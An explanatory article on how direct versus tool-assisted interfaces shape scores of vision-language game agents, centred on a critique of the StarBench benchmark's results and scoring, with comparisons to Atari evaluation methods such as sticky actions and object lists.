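# Direct and tool-assisted control in evaluations of vision-language game agents

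## How a game agent sees and acts

A vision-language model (VLM) is an AI model that takes images and text as input and produces text. A VLM and software that carries out its text commands in a video game together form a game agent. Researchers test models this way because games require them to perceive a changing scene, plan and act in a single task, and because most games keep score. The tests differ in how they connect the model to the game. Some give the model only images of the screen and require it to respond with key presses and mouse clicks, as a human player would. Others add a written description of the scene, or accept a command such as "use skill on enemy 2" and have a program do the clicking.

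The interface determines what an agent observes and which actions it may send. Under direct control, the agent sees only screenshots and must produce key presses, mouse movements and clicks itself. Under tool-assisted control, it gets help with seeing, acting, or both. Both terms come from *StarBench* (Zhang, Guo and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark that uses a role-playing game.

### One step of play

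Play runs in a loop. In each round of *GameWorld*, a benchmark of browser games (Ouyang, Hu and colleagues, 2026), the software captures a screenshot, optionally pauses the game, queries the model, resumes the game, turns the model's answer into an action and executes it. It then records the state of the game and checks progress, which matters for scoring.

The harness is the software that runs this loop. It gives the model prompts, memory and tools, and carries out the model's actions. *MedicalHarness* (2026), which compares harnesses on medical tasks, defines a harness as three procedures. The first builds what the model sees, the second executes actions and collects the next observation, and the third decides when to stop. A score therefore reflects both the model and the harness. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, makes the same point about agent evaluations in general.

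An agent can fail because of the screenshot itself, which contains only what the game draws at that moment. Hidden state is information inside the game that the screen does not show, such as an enemy behind a wall or the number of turns before a boss can repeat its strongest attack. An agent cannot recover it from a single frame, however well it reads images, although an agent with a memory may infer some of it from earlier frames. An interface can supply hidden state by querying the game's program. *LiveCraft* (Xie, Hong and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark built on Minecraft, includes a set of tools that reports nearby objects even when something blocks the view of them. A screenshot can also lack things that a person at the same computer would see. Anthropic's *Best practices for computer and browser use with Claude* (2026) gives the example of drop-down menus that the operating system draws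 outside the captured browser view. The failure then looks like the model's error, even though the screenshot did not include the menu.

The picture is then usually scaled down. According to Anthropic's developer guide *Coordinates and bounding boxes*, Claude takes in an image as patches of 28 × 28 pixels, and models on the standard resolution tier accept at most 1,568 patches. A 1920 × 1080 screenshot would need 69 × 39 = 2,691 patches, so it is reduced to 1456 × 819, which needs 52 × 30 = 1,560. Models on the higher tier accept the same screenshot at full size, so two models can receive the same scene at different resolutions. Scaling down affects small details most. In one of Anthropic's examples, a checkbox 16 pixels wide on a 3840 × 2160 display is about 5 pixels wide at 1280 × 720. A zoom function helps by letting the model inspect part of the screen at higher resolution.

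Next the model has to read the screenshot, and it can misread it. *Naive Visual Memory is Not Enough* (Choi, Ko and colleagues, 2026), a study of agents that operate ordinary desktop and web software, describes models that mistake a closed menu for an open one or misidentify the selected object. Two kinds of program can do part of this reading for the model. Optical character recognition (OCR) reads the text in an image, and a detector finds objects in a screenshot and returns their labels and positions. Their results reach the model as a text observation, a written description of the game's state that is added to the screenshot or replaces it. OCR only supplies text that was already on the screen, but a text observation can also come directly from the game's program, and then it may include hidden state, which no player could see.

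The model chooses a move based on its reading of the game. It may choose badly even when it has every relevant fact, and neither a detector nor an exact mouse pointer will correct that. It may also choose too late if the game keeps running while it thinks. Ouyang and colleagues note that two seconds can be enough for a character to fall off a platform. Pausing the game until the model answers removes the penalty for slowness, but it can distort comparisons between agents if only some of them get the pause.

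The agent must then turn its choice into a command. A primitive action is a single key press, mouse movement or click, as a human player's devices would send it. The model typically writes this action as text, such as click(1069, 318). This requires grounding, which means linking an intention to the right key or place on the screen. According to *Covering Human Action Space for Computer Use* (2026), early computer-use agents avoided most of this difficulty because their harnesses split the screen into numbered elements and the model picked a number. Newer agents output coordinates directly. Some answers never become actions because the model replies in ordinary prose or outputs a mouse click in a game that allows only the keyboard.

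Errors can also arise in execution. The model's coordinates refer to the image it received or to an agreed grid, and the harness must convert them to screen positions. The agent in *SCALECUA* (2026) gives click positions on a 1000 × 1000 grid, which the harness scales to a 1280 × 800 screen. If a harness skips this conversion, clicks land in the wrong place even if the model locates the target correctly. Timing matters too, since pressing the jump key a moment early can send a character into a pit.

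Two kinds of help deal with grounding and execution. A named action is a command, such as "use skill on enemy 2", that software translates into primitive actions. A macro is one command that carries out a whole routine, such as finding a path and walking it. A macro that picks the route also makes decisions that the model would otherwise make. Ouyang and colleagues rule out macros for this reason. In their benchmark, a fixed parser maps each named action to one low-level command, and a model may not bundle several distinct decisions into a single step.

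Finally, the model has to identify the result of its action from the new screenshot. One failure Choi and colleagues report is that the agent continues its plan as if a failed action had succeeded. A short text message reporting the result of each action can prevent this.

### One turn, played twice

In a hypothetical turn-based battle on a 1920 × 1080 screen, the agent controls a mage facing a knight on the left with 60% of its health and a healer on the right with 8%. The mage can throw a frost lance, which removes up to 35% of a target's health and uses the team's last skill point. The healer moves next and, if it is still alive, will restore the knight to full health. The best move is to throw the lance at the healer. To throw it, a player clicks the target and presses E. If the click hits nothing, the game keeps its default target, the leftmost enemy.

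Suppose that, under direct control, the lance hits the knight. The healer then undoes the damage, and the skill point is gone. Each row below is a separate run that ends this way.

| Cause | Healer's health, as the model reads it | Intended target | Command | Where the click lands |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misreading | 80% | Knight | click(387, 318) | On the knight |
| Misclick | 8% | Healer | click(1069, 318) | On empty ground, so the knight stays selected |
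| Bad decision | 8% | Knight | click(387, 318) | On the knight |

In the first run, the model misreads the healer's health as 80%. A healer at 80% would survive the lance, so the model's choice to attack the more dangerous fighter is sensible. In the third run, the model reads the number correctly but fails to account for what the healer will do next. Both runs produce the same click, so an evaluator who looks only at the clicks cannot tell the two errors apart.

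The harness caused the misclick, since the model pointed at the right spot. In the shrunken image of 1456 × 819 pixels, the healer stands at (1069, 318). The harness should have multiplied both numbers by 1920/1456, about 1.319, to get (1410, 419) on the real screen. It left them unchanged, so the click landed about 340 pixels too far to the left. The lance would also have hit the knight if the harness had scaled the coordinates correctly but the model had pointed at the wrong spot.

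Researchers who label failures by hand or with another model try to separate such cases by looking at what the agent intended. Choi and colleagues count a miss as a grounding error only if the agent's written reasoning names the correct target. *OSReward* (2026), which classifies failures of computer-using agents, limits "action errors" to cases where the plan and target were both right. This method works only to the extent that the written reasoning reflects how the model reached its choice. *Tactile* (Liu, Zhong and Shi, 2026) attributes the difficulty to screenshot control, which merges picking a target, acting on it and checking the result into one ambiguous operation.

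Under tool-assisted control, the same turn starts with a detector that finds two figures, labels them "enemy 1, knight" and "enemy 2, healer", and returns a box around each. OCR reads the two health values and the single skill point. The model receives all this as text along with the screenshot and outputs a named action, "mage, skill, enemy 2". Software then looks up the healer's box, clicks its centre and presses E.

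The model no longer has to read a small number or produce a coordinate, so it is much less likely to misread the screen or misclick, but it is just as likely to make a bad decision. If it answers "mage, skill, enemy 1", the software will correctly target the knight, even though the knight is the wrong choice. The tools can also introduce errors. If OCR turns 8% into 80%, the lance is wasted just as it would be if the model had misread the number itself. And if the agent does better with the tools, the improvement alone does not show whether the text or the named action was responsible, since both were added together.

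### The interface as two functions

A partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP) describes an agent that must act without seeing everything that matters. Hu, Liu and colleagues (2026) use this model for software in general in *Reinforcement Learning in GUI Agents*, a survey of agents that operate graphical user interfaces, and Zhang and colleagues use it for battles. The state *s* is the complete condition of the game, including health, energy and internal timers. The observation *o* is what the agent receives. The action *a* changes the state, sometimes partly by chance, as when a blow lands as a critical hit. A reward measures how well things went. Because one observation is rarely enough to determine the state, the agent chooses each action based on the history of observations and actions so far.

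An interface is a pair of functions that connect the model to this process. The function *f* maps the state *s* to an observation, *o* = *f*(*s*), and *g* maps the model's output *y* to an action in the game, *a* = *g*(*y*).

Under direct control, *f* draws the scene, captures it and shrinks it, while *g* does little more than convert coordinates and send a click. OCR and detectors change *f* by adding text *h*(*p*(*s*)), which is computed from the full-size screenshot *p*(*s*). The agent receives this text with the shrunken screenshot, but an agent that could read the full-size screenshot perfectly would gain nothing from the text. A query to the game's program adds information *k*(*s*), computed from the state itself, which can help even that agent.

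Named actions make *g* more complex. To carry out "use skill on enemy 2", the software must find enemy 2, so *g* depends on the current screen or state as well as the model's output. A macro sends a series of primitive actions for a single choice by the model, often checking the state between them.

The clock determines how much the state changes between an observation and the action that responds to it. It is part of neither function, so Xie and colleagues treat it as a setting separate from the interface.

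### Why a score does not carry over

A score under one interface does not predict a score under another, because each interface leaves a different part of the work to the model. In an invented example, a turn succeeds only if the agent reads, decides and clicks correctly, and errors in the three steps are independent. Agent A reads correctly 99% of the time, decides correctly 70% and clicks correctly 99%, so it succeeds on 0.99 × 0.70 × 0.99, or about 69%, of turns. Agent B's rates are 80%, 95% and 80%, so it succeeds on about 61%. A is the better player under direct control, but if both agents have flawless tools for reading and clicking, B succeeds on 95% of turns and A on 70%. Real errors are not independent, but the ranking can still reverse whenever agents have different weaknesses.

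This matters more because agents mostly cannot count on having tools where they are used. Hu and colleagues point out that the great majority of real-world software offers no programmatic access, including old business systems in finance and healthcare and proprietary industrial controls. An agent that works from the screen can in principle operate anything a person can, but its observations are much harder to interpret. Many desktop programs do expose a structured description of their buttons and text fields, originally for screen readers and other aids for disabled users. But Liu and colleagues warn that these descriptions are often incomplete, out of date or misleading. They add that an agent may have to rely on OCR or plain vision for custom-drawn areas and image-only controls.

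Ouyang and colleagues had to design a separate set of named actions for every game in their benchmark. They list this among the benchmark's limitations, since each new game requires a new set.

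## StarBench and its two modes of control

StarBench, which Zhang, Guo and colleagues released in October 2025, tests the same models in the same battles under two interfaces. The battles take place in *Honkai: Star Rail*, a commercial role-playing game from HoYoverse, and the agents use the same client as ordinary players.

In combat, fighters take turns in an order that depends on their speed. According to Prima Games' *How turn-based combat works in Honkai Star Rail*, a character can make a basic attack, which earns skill points, or use a stronger skill, which requires them. Each character also has an ultimate, a special move that charges during the fight and can be triggered at any time, even outside that character's turn. Enemies have elemental weaknesses, and attacks of the matching element break their shields faster. A good player saves skill points for when they are needed and picks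 targets by weakness, but has little need for fast reactions.

StarBench has eight tasks. Five are boss fights from a mode called Echo of War, listed in the results as Cocolia, Phantylia, Swarm King, Theater and Feixiao. The other three (Memory of Chaos, Pure Fiction and Apocalyptic Shadow) are challenge modes that award a score. Each agent plays every task eight times with a standard team.

### Two ways to give the same order

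Under direct control, the model responds to each screenshot with pixel coordinates on the 1920 × 1080 screen and a key press. By default, the game puts basic attacks on Q, skills on E and ultimates on the number keys, so a player can choose a move without the mouse and needs it mostly to choose a target. According to the fan-edited Honkai: Star Rail Wiki, clicking an ability also works, as does clicking the enemy already selected.

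Under tool-assisted control, the model answers with a triple (character, move, target), and software turns it into clicks and key presses. YOLOv8, a general-purpose detector that Zhang, Guo and colleagues fine-tuned on about 400 images per task, finds the targets on the screen. PaddleOCR, an open-source OCR program, reads values such as health and skill points and passes them to the model as text. The buttons stay in the same place, so the software stores their positions. With eight tasks, the team needed about 3,200 screenshots before any agent could play with the full set of tools.

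A run ends with a victory, a defeat or ten invalid decisions in a row, which count as a defeat. Under direct control, a decision is invalid if the answer is empty or the click misses the on-screen control it needed to hit. Under tool-assisted control, a decision is invalid if the software cannot translate the triple or if the triple breaks the rules of the game, such as by using a skill when the team has no skill points left. A model that takes too long forfeits the decision, which still counts against its budget.

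### Scoring

For the boss fights, StarBench reports the win rate, the number of decisions an agent needed to win (infinite if it lost) and a reward from 0 to 100. Half of the reward for each decision depends on the team's health, including whether the agent heals in time, and half depends on the damage the active character deals.

In practice, this reward barely separates narrow defeats from hopeless ones. Agents that never beat a boss have rewards of at most 4.1 for that boss, while those with even one win in eight have rewards of at least 44. The reward therefore adds almost nothing to the win rate when the win rate is zero, which is when a finer measure would have been most useful.

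The challenge modes measure time in units of "action value", the game's internal clock for battles. In Memory of Chaos the first cycle lasts 150 units and each later one 100. If an agent has used *A* units, and *A* is at least 150, it has used up

*C* = 1 + ⌊(*A* − 150)/100⌋

cycles, where the brackets mean rounding down. An agent that wins after 370 units has used 1 + 2 = 3 cycles, and its score is the number of cycles left in its budget. Pure Fiction counts the points earned for defeating enemies within 450 units. Apocalyptic Shadow uses the game's own score, which combines damage to the boss with a bonus for remaining time.

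### What happened with and without tools

Zhang, Guo and colleagues tested GPT-4o-mini, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Flash. They also ran the tool-assisted mode without OCR, keeping the detector and the triples. The table gives win rates in percent.

| Agent | Cocolia | Phantylia | Swarm King | Theater | Feixiao | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All three models, direct control | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
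| GPT-4o-mini, tools without OCR | 62.5 | 37.5 | 12.5 | 25 | 25 | 32.5 |
| GPT-4o-mini, all tools | 100 | 100 | 50 | 100 | 100 | 90 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, tools without OCR | 62.5 | 25 | 12.5 | 37.5 | 25 | 32.5 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, all tools | 100 | 87.5 | 37.5 | 87.5 | 62.5 | 75 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash, tools without OCR | 12.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2.5 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash, all tools | 12.5 | 12.5 | 0 | 0 | 12.5 | 7.5 |
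| Random legal moves, with tools | 25 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 5 |
| People | 100 | 90 | 90 | 90 | 100 | 94 |

None of the three models won a fight under direct control, and all of them also failed in the challenge modes. With all the tools, GPT-4o-mini came close to the ten human players, whose experience ranged from none to more than 200 hours of play. Against Cocolia, it needed 31.4 decisions on average, compared with 30.3 for the humans. Their results differed clearly only against the Swarm King.

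Zhang, Guo and colleagues conclude that the models could handle combat but could not click accurately. They describe direct-control runs in which a model clicked on the scenery, so the game kept its default target and the model kept hitting the leftmost enemy with basic attacks, never using a skill.

Other tests of models from that period make this plausible. *ScreenSpot-Pro* (2025) asks models to point at targets in high-resolution screenshots of professional software, and GPT-4o, a larger model than GPT-4o-mini, hit 0.8% of them. *ProBench* (2025), a benchmark for agents that operate ordinary apps and websites, attributes the poor results of GPT-4o and Claude 4 Sonnet mainly to their inability to locate things on the screen. In one case, Claude missed the search box on Airbnb's home page and then failed every Airbnb task.

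The runs without OCR complicate the diagnosis. The models still did not have to find pixel coordinates, yet GPT-4o-mini dropped from 36 wins in 40 boss fights to 13, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet from 30 to 13. Everything the OCR program supplied was already visible on the screen, so the drop reflects how poorly these models read small text in a crowded picture. Zhang, Guo and colleagues report that models without OCR misread characters' health and forgot to use a healing ultimate when health was low. The models also attempted illegal moves, and because ten of those in a row end a run, some of the lost fights may be runs that this rule cut short.

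Direct control omits the same text. A model with perfect aim and GPT-4o-mini's visual perception would presumably have won about a third of its direct-control fights, so inaccurate pointing cannot explain the whole gap between 0% and 90%.

Crediting the detector and triples with 13 wins and the text with the other 23 would be misleading, because that split depends on the order in which the tools are added. Adding the text first would probably have produced no extra wins, since an agent that cannot click loses no matter what it reads. StarBench's main comparison changes observation and action together, and no run combines OCR text with raw clicks, so the results cannot show how much each kind of help contributes by itself.

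The prompt also affected results when the interface stayed the same. Zhang, Guo and colleagues tried two common prompting methods on GPT-4o-mini with all the tools. ReAct has a model alternate between written reasoning and actions, and Reflexion has it criticise its earlier attempts. Both did worse overall than the plain prompt, winning 23 and 24 of 40 fights respectively, compared with 36. The plain prompt's 90% win rate is therefore a result for GPT-4o-mini with that prompt and all the tools.

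Some of the step counts also look wrong. Without OCR, Claude 3.5 Sonnet beat the Swarm King once in eight attempts, but the results list its number of decisions as 134.2 ± 17.1. A single win would give a whole number with no spread. GPT-4o-mini's entry for the same boss, also based on one win, has a spread of 18.5. Either these averages include something besides wins or they contain errors. The win rates do not have this problem, so they are the safer basis for judging the effect of OCR.

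### How much of the play is in the tools

The random player in the table chooses among the legal moves through the tool-assisted interface. It ignores the picture and has no plan, but it still beat Cocolia in two of eight fights. All three models did worse than that without tools. On this boss, part of the gap between the two modes therefore comes from the interface rather than the model's intelligence. The interface filters out illegal moves and makes sure that each attack reaches a real target, which is sometimes enough to beat a weak boss.

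Gemini 1.5 Flash, with every tool available, beat Cocolia only once, one win fewer than the random player. That difference is too small to be meaningful over eight fights, but there is no sign that the model's decisions helped. The random player also has the advantage that it cannot choose an illegal move, so the ten-decision rule never counts against it.

The results against the other bosses reflect better on the models. GPT-4o-mini won 28 of 32 fights against them with all the tools and 8 of 32 without OCR. Random play never beat any of these bosses, so the tools alone do not explain the wins.

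It is less clear how much strategy those wins required. *Honkai: Star Rail* has an auto-battle function that plays for the user by fixed rules, which the Honkai: Star Rail Wiki describes. The function uses skills more readily when the team has more skill points, and it tends to attack enemies with a matching weakness. It uses most ultimates as soon as they are ready, but holds healing ultimates until an ally is down to 50% health. The function is part of the game, so it doesn't need to read the screen or aim a mouse.

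In the three challenge modes, auto-battle played about as well as people. It finished Memory of Chaos with 18 cycles left, compared with 17 for the human players and 16 for GPT-4o-mini with tools. In Pure Fiction it scored 7,120, compared with 7,560 for the humans and 7,246 for GPT-4o-mini, and in Apocalyptic Shadow it scored 3,202, compared with 3,240 and 2,804. These modes evidently leave little room to improve on competent routine play, so a model that approaches the human score has learned to do roughly what a short list of rules does. The boss results include no auto-battle figures, so it is unclear whether the same holds for the fights where GPT-4o-mini did best.

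### What could produce a zero

Under direct control, every model scored 0% on every task, so these scores cannot be used to rank the models. With tools, however, GPT-4o-mini won twelve times as many boss fights as Gemini 1.5 Flash. The direct-control scores also cannot be used to identify why a model failed, because quite different faults lead to the same zero.

One possible cause is the format of the coordinates. *PointerBench* (Sacco, Pandey and colleagues, 2026) asked models to point at precise spots in screenshots of 1024 × 768 pixels and to answer in pixels. Gemini 3.7 Flash mostly answered on a scale from 0 to 1000 instead, and scored 3.1%. Converting its answers to pixels raised its score to 78.1%. The same conversion raised Qwen3.8 Max's score from 2.8% to 55.4%, so most of both models' errors came from the scale they used rather than from failing to locate the targets.

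The same mistake in StarBench would send clicks far from their targets, much like the unconverted click in the earlier example of the mage and the healer. It is unknown whether any of the three models made this mistake, but a win rate of zero and the observation that most clicks landed in the wrong place are both consistent with it.

Bad aim does not explain why an agent that never uses a skill failed to press the key for it. Zhang, Guo and colleagues argue that a model may correctly decide on an ultimate and then fail to click its icon. But direct control includes the keyboard, where E triggers a skill and a number key triggers an ultimate. An agent that never presses E may not have known the controls, may have insisted on clicking icons, or may have made a poor decision.

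The rule about ten invalid decisions can turn a moderate weakness into almost certain defeat. Suppose that each attempt at a click has a 30% chance of being valid, independently of previous attempts, and that a battle takes 31 decisions, about as many as GPT-4o-mini needed against Cocolia. The chance of ten misses in a row on any one decision is 0.7¹⁰, or 2.8%, so the chance of completing all 31 decisions without such a streak is 0.972³¹, or about 41%. That chance rises to 97% if accuracy is 50% and falls to 3% if accuracy is 20%. At 30% accuracy, an agent would get through the 85 decisions of the longer Theater fight without such a streak in about 9% of runs, and it could still lose some of those.

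In practice, misses are correlated, because a model that sees an unchanged screen will often click the same wrong spot again. Long streaks of misses are therefore more likely than this calculation implies, and an agent that hits a fifth of its targets could end up with the same score as one that hits none.

A separate pointing test would have narrowed down the possible explanations. *VideoGameBench* (Zhang, Griffiths and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark of 1990s video games in which models also work from raw screen images, included such a test. In a simple practice game, the models had to click on ten circles that appeared one at a time. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Pro hit all ten, GPT-4o hit three and Gemini 2.0 Flash hit none. On the full games, these four models scored between 0% and 0.48%, so the practice game revealed differences that the main benchmark almost completely hid, and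 showed that a model can click accurately and still make almost no progress. One of the researchers then finished the practice games through the same kind of interface, which made a broken harness an unlikely explanation. StarBench's human results provide no such check because they do not distinguish between the two modes.

Another way to find the fault is to remove one part of the task at a time. Kim, Son and Oh (2026), in *IGG*, did this with tasks in which the agent first has to uncover a hidden target, for example by scrolling, and then click it. Qwen3-VL succeeded in 30.8% of cases on its own, 33.9% when told which interaction to perform, and 81.9% when the interaction was performed for it. The model evidently had little trouble recognising the target or deciding what to do, but failed at carrying out the interaction. The equivalent test in StarBench would be to tell the model the right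 move and target and let it do the clicking. If it still lost every fight, the case for a pointing problem would be much stronger.

### Newer models

All three models date from 2024, and nobody appears to have published StarBench results for newer ones. Tests of pointing suggest that newer models would get different results under direct control. On ScreenSpot-Pro, GPT-4o hit 0.8% of the targets. *GroundAnything* (2026) reports 93.17% for GPT-6 Astra. In the tests by Sacco and colleagues, Claude Fable 5 averaged 83.2% on targets that include spreadsheet borders a few pixels wide and the gap between two letters, both far smaller than an enemy in a battle scene.

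Newer models can also take in larger images. A StarBench screen has about 2.07 million pixels. *GUI-Lens* (2026) lists default limits of 10.24 million pixels for GPT-5.5 and 2,000 pixels on the longer side for Claude Opus 4.7, so both could receive the screen at full size. That should help them read the small health figures as well as point accurately. Gemma-4-31B, another current model, accepts only about 0.65 million pixels, too few for the full screen.

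However, models did poorly in *Game Ground Bench* (Qi, Li and colleagues, 2026) when locating objects and controls in 1,335 images from ten kinds of games, especially in complex scenes. Game art differs a good deal from office software, so a high score on ScreenSpot-Pro may not fully carry over to games. Models also struggle when finding the target takes spatial reasoning. On such tasks in *GUI-Primitives* (2026), the best model, Claude Opus 4.7, hit 32.4% of the targets, while people picked the right one 96.9% of the time under a somewhat different procedure. Finding "the enemy to the right of the healer" takes this kind of reasoning, although a StarBench agent can instead identify an enemy by its appearance.

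A leading model of late 2026 would probably win at least one of the 40 boss fights under direct control. The game can be played from the screen. *Lumine* (2025), an agent trained to play *Genshin Impact* with keyboard and mouse, carried some of its skills over to *Honkai: Star Rail*, as the blogger Hussey notes. How many fights a current general-purpose model would win can only be guessed. It would need to aim well, know the keys and avoid streaks of invalid clicks, and the pointing tests cover only aim.

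### Asking for help

StarBench also tests whether an agent knows when to seek advice. Before each run in the tool-assisted mode, the model can ask for brief guidance or start playing. Zhang, Guo and colleagues report how often each model asked and what they call the effect of asking. This effect is the average of *S*ₖ − *S*ₖ₋₁ over all runs in which the model asked, where *S*ₖ is the score in run *k*, excluding run 1 because it has no previous score. They conclude that asking helps when models do it judiciously.

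The measure breaks down when a model asks every time, as happened in most of the challenge modes. With eight runs there are then seven differences, and nearly everything cancels:

[(*S*₂ − *S*₁) + (*S*₃ − *S*₂) + … + (*S*₈ − *S*₇)] / 7 = (*S*₈ − *S*₁) / 7

The middle six runs cancel out completely, leaving only the trend from the first run to the last. The model asked before both of those runs, so the trend contains no comparison between asking and not asking.

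None of the reported figures fits the formula. The table covers the challenge modes in which a model asked before every run, except for Gemini's attempts at Memory of Chaos, which all failed. The last column shows by how much the final score would have to exceed the first for the reported effect to be correct.

| Model and mode | Mean score, no asking | Mean score, asking | Reported effect | Implied gain, first to last run |
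|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Memory of Chaos | 16 | 16 | 16 | 112 |
| GPT-4o-mini, Pure Fiction | 7,246 | 10,280 | 10,800 | 75,600 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Pure Fiction | 7,235 | 8,000 | 6,400 | 44,800 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash, Pure Fiction | 1,780 | 2,000 | 2,000 | 14,000 |
| GPT-4o-mini, Apocalyptic Shadow | 2,804 | 2,810 | 3,002 | 21,014 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Apocalyptic Shadow | 2,833 | 2,825 | 2,817 | 19,719 |
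| Gemini 1.5 Flash, Apocalyptic Shadow | 476 | 380 | 380 | 2,660 |

These gains are impossible or close to it. GPT-4o-mini's last run in Apocalyptic Shadow would have had to score more than 21,000 points, while people averaged 3,240. Gemini's gain in Pure Fiction is inconsistent with its reported standard deviation of 120. If two of eight scores are 14,000 apart, the standard deviation is at least 3,500, even when the other six are exactly halfway between them.

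Most of the effects are close to the mean scores, and two of Gemini's are identical to them. Subtracting zero instead of the previous score would produce this pattern. Whatever the cause, the figures do not measure improvement. In Apocalyptic Shadow, Gemini scored lower with asking than without it, but its reported effect is a gain of 380 points.

The boss fights have a different problem because their score is the negative of the number of decisions, and a defeat counts as infinitely many. The difference between a victory and a defeat is therefore infinite, and the difference between two defeats is undefined. Gemini asked before 39 of its 40 fights and lost 36, but its reported effect is 47.4. The calculation must have used a finite number for defeats, and the result depends on that number.

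Even a corrected calculation would overstate the benefit of asking for advice. Zhang, Guo and colleagues observe that in the boss fights, models typically asked only after losing. The next run cannot end worse than a defeat, and it will sometimes end better by luck alone. An agent that wins half its fights at random would therefore appear to benefit from advice that contained no information.

StarBench also reports an "efficiency", which divides the effect by the number of times the model asked. The effect is already an average per request, so this divides by the number of requests twice. A model that rarely asks therefore gets a high efficiency almost automatically. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which asked before only nine of its 40 boss fights, has the highest efficiency.

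Comparing average results with and without the option to ask avoids most of these problems. In the boss fights, the three models together won 69 of 120 without it and 70 with it. Claude 3.5 Sonnet rose from 30 wins to 34 and Gemini from 3 to 4, while GPT-4o-mini fell from 36 to 32, mostly because its win rate against Phantylia dropped from 100% to 62.5%. With eight fights per boss, differences of this size may well be due to chance. The one clear exception is Pure Fiction, where GPT-4o-mini's mean score rose from 7,246 to 10,280, well above the human average, so the guidance probably did improve its play in that mode.

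## Atari and StarCraft II

StarBench's two modes differ in both what an agent sees and how it acts. On the Atari 2600, a game console from 1977, researchers have often changed only the observation and kept the joystick. Most of them use *The Arcade Learning Environment* (Bellemare, Naddaf and colleagues, 2012), software that runs the console's games on an ordinary computer.

An agent using this Atari software can observe either the screen, which is 160 pixels wide and 210 high with up to 128 colours, or the console's entire 128-byte working memory. In both cases, the agent chooses from 18 joystick actions, which consist of nine stick positions, each with or without the button pressed.

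The console's 1,024 bits of memory include state that the screen doesn't show. Machado, Bellemare and colleagues (2017) note in *Revisiting the Arcade Learning Environment* that the memory and the joystick input together are enough to infer what the console will do next. An agent that fully understood the memory would gain nothing from the picture.

Bellemare and colleagues tested whether access to the memory helps in practice by running one simple learning algorithm on five descriptions of the game. Four came from the screen, and the fifth consisted of the memory bits and pairs of bits. On each of 55 games, the agents trained for 5,000 episodes and were then evaluated on 500 more. The most successful screen description, BASS, lists which colours appear in which parts of the screen. The agent that used it scored significantly higher than the memory agent on 29 games and significantly lower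 on 20. The memory agent outscored the best screen agent by 44 to 16 in *Boxing* but scored only 304 to its 3,365 in *Zaxxon*.

More information therefore did not reliably lead to better play. The form of the information also mattered. *OCAtari* (Delfosse, Blüml and colleagues, 2023) explains that a single byte of memory can combine an object's type, its orientation and part of its position. A more powerful learner might be able to separate these, so the result partly reflects the algorithm used.

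Access to the environment's save and restore functions made far more difference, because it lets a program try a move, see the outcome and go back. Bellemare and colleagues used it for a search method called UCT, which took about 15 seconds to choose each move. UCT scored 290,700 in *Asterix*, where the best learning agent scored 987. Both played the same game with the same joystick, but UCT could take back moves, which no human player can do.

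### Repeated and sticky actions

Agents rarely play Atari games exactly as the console runs them. Most use frame skipping, in which the software repeats each chosen action for several frames, typically four or five. The console draws 60 frames a second, so an agent that chooses an action every five frames makes 12 decisions a second. Frame skipping makes learning easier, but the agent can no longer time a move to the exact frame.

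Most systems also stack several recent frames into one observation, because a single frame doesn't show which way a ball is moving. Many also merge neighbouring frames, because the console sometimes drew an object only on every other frame. The slow-fading phosphors of a 1970s television hid these gaps, so a single captured frame can lack an object that players saw on the screen.

The best-known agent of this type is the deep Q-network (DQN), which Mnih and colleagues introduced in 2013. It is a neural network that takes four stacked grey screen images, shrunk to 84 × 84 pixels, and estimates how many points each joystick action will eventually bring. Machado and colleagues call it the first algorithm to reach human-level control in a large fraction of Atari games. By 2020 a later agent, Agent57, had outperformed the standard human benchmark. DQN learned each game separately. The usual training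 run is 200 million frames, or about 38 days of continuous play, so its scores are not comparable with those of a VLM that has never practised the game.

An agent can score well without using the screen. The original console had no source of randomness, so the same sequence of actions always led to the same outcome. Machado and colleagues demonstrate this problem using the Brute, a program that records everything it has tried and replays the best sequence so far, with an occasional random change. In an earlier comparison, the Brute beat the best learning method of the time on 45 of 55 games.

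The proposed remedy is sticky actions, which give the environment a 25% chance on every frame of repeating the previous action instead of executing the new one. The table gives average scores with and without this rule.

| Game | Brute, normal | Brute, sticky | DQN, normal | DQN, sticky |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Asterix* | 6,909 | 308 | 3,501 | 3,123 |
| *Beam Rider* | 1,132 | 428 | 4,687 | 4,552 |
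| *Freeway* | 1.1 | 0.0 | 32.2 | 31.6 |
| *Seaquest* | 621 | 81 | 1,397 | 1,431 |
| *Space Invaders* | 1,432 | 148 | 673 | 687 |

The delay from sticky actions is tiny. With a 25% chance of repetition, a new action starts on average 0.25/0.75, or a third of a frame, late (about six thousandths of a second), and only one action in 16 is delayed by two frames or more. A player who watches the screen can correct for this, but the Brute cannot, because its memorised sequence no longer leads to the same situations. It scores about twice as much as DQN in *Asterix* and *Space Invaders* without sticky actions, but falls far behind in both games with them.

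### Lists of objects

Delfosse and colleagues built a version of the environment that lists the type, position, size and colour of each object in the game. It can get this list by looking for known colours on the screen or by decoding the console's memory. Decoding the memory is about 50 times faster and also keeps track of objects missing from the current frame, such as a ghost in *Ms. Pac-Man* that has blinked off.

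The object list also omits the maze in *Ms. Pac-Man*, which Delfosse and colleagues treat as background, although a player needs it to choose a route. An object list can therefore give an agent more information than the screen in one respect and less in another.

Trained agents do well with such lists. Delfosse and colleagues used PPO, a common reinforcement learning algorithm, to train agents on object positions from the last two frames. Across eight games, these agents played at least as well as PPO agents that learned from pixels. *Deep Reinforcement Learning via Object-Centric Attention* (2025) reports a similar result for images in which everything except the objects is masked. *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence* (2025) reports that object inputs help agents cope when a game's appearance changes, but that agents still rely on shortcuts that fail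 when its rules change.

For language models, an object list can replace vision. In *Frog Soup*, Li, Hao and Fulop (2025) showed GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet frames from *Frogger*, a game in which the player guides a frog across a busy road and a river. Both models noticed the gap between the frog and the next car, but they misjudged its size and hopped into traffic. Li and colleagues then gave object lists to o3-mini, a reasoning model. Without any examples or practice, it scored up to 32 points and reached the tenth of twelve lanes. Because the experiment changed both the model and the observation, it cannot show how much the list contributed. Objects in the frog's own lane also disappeared from the list, which caused the agent to run into cars there repeatedly.

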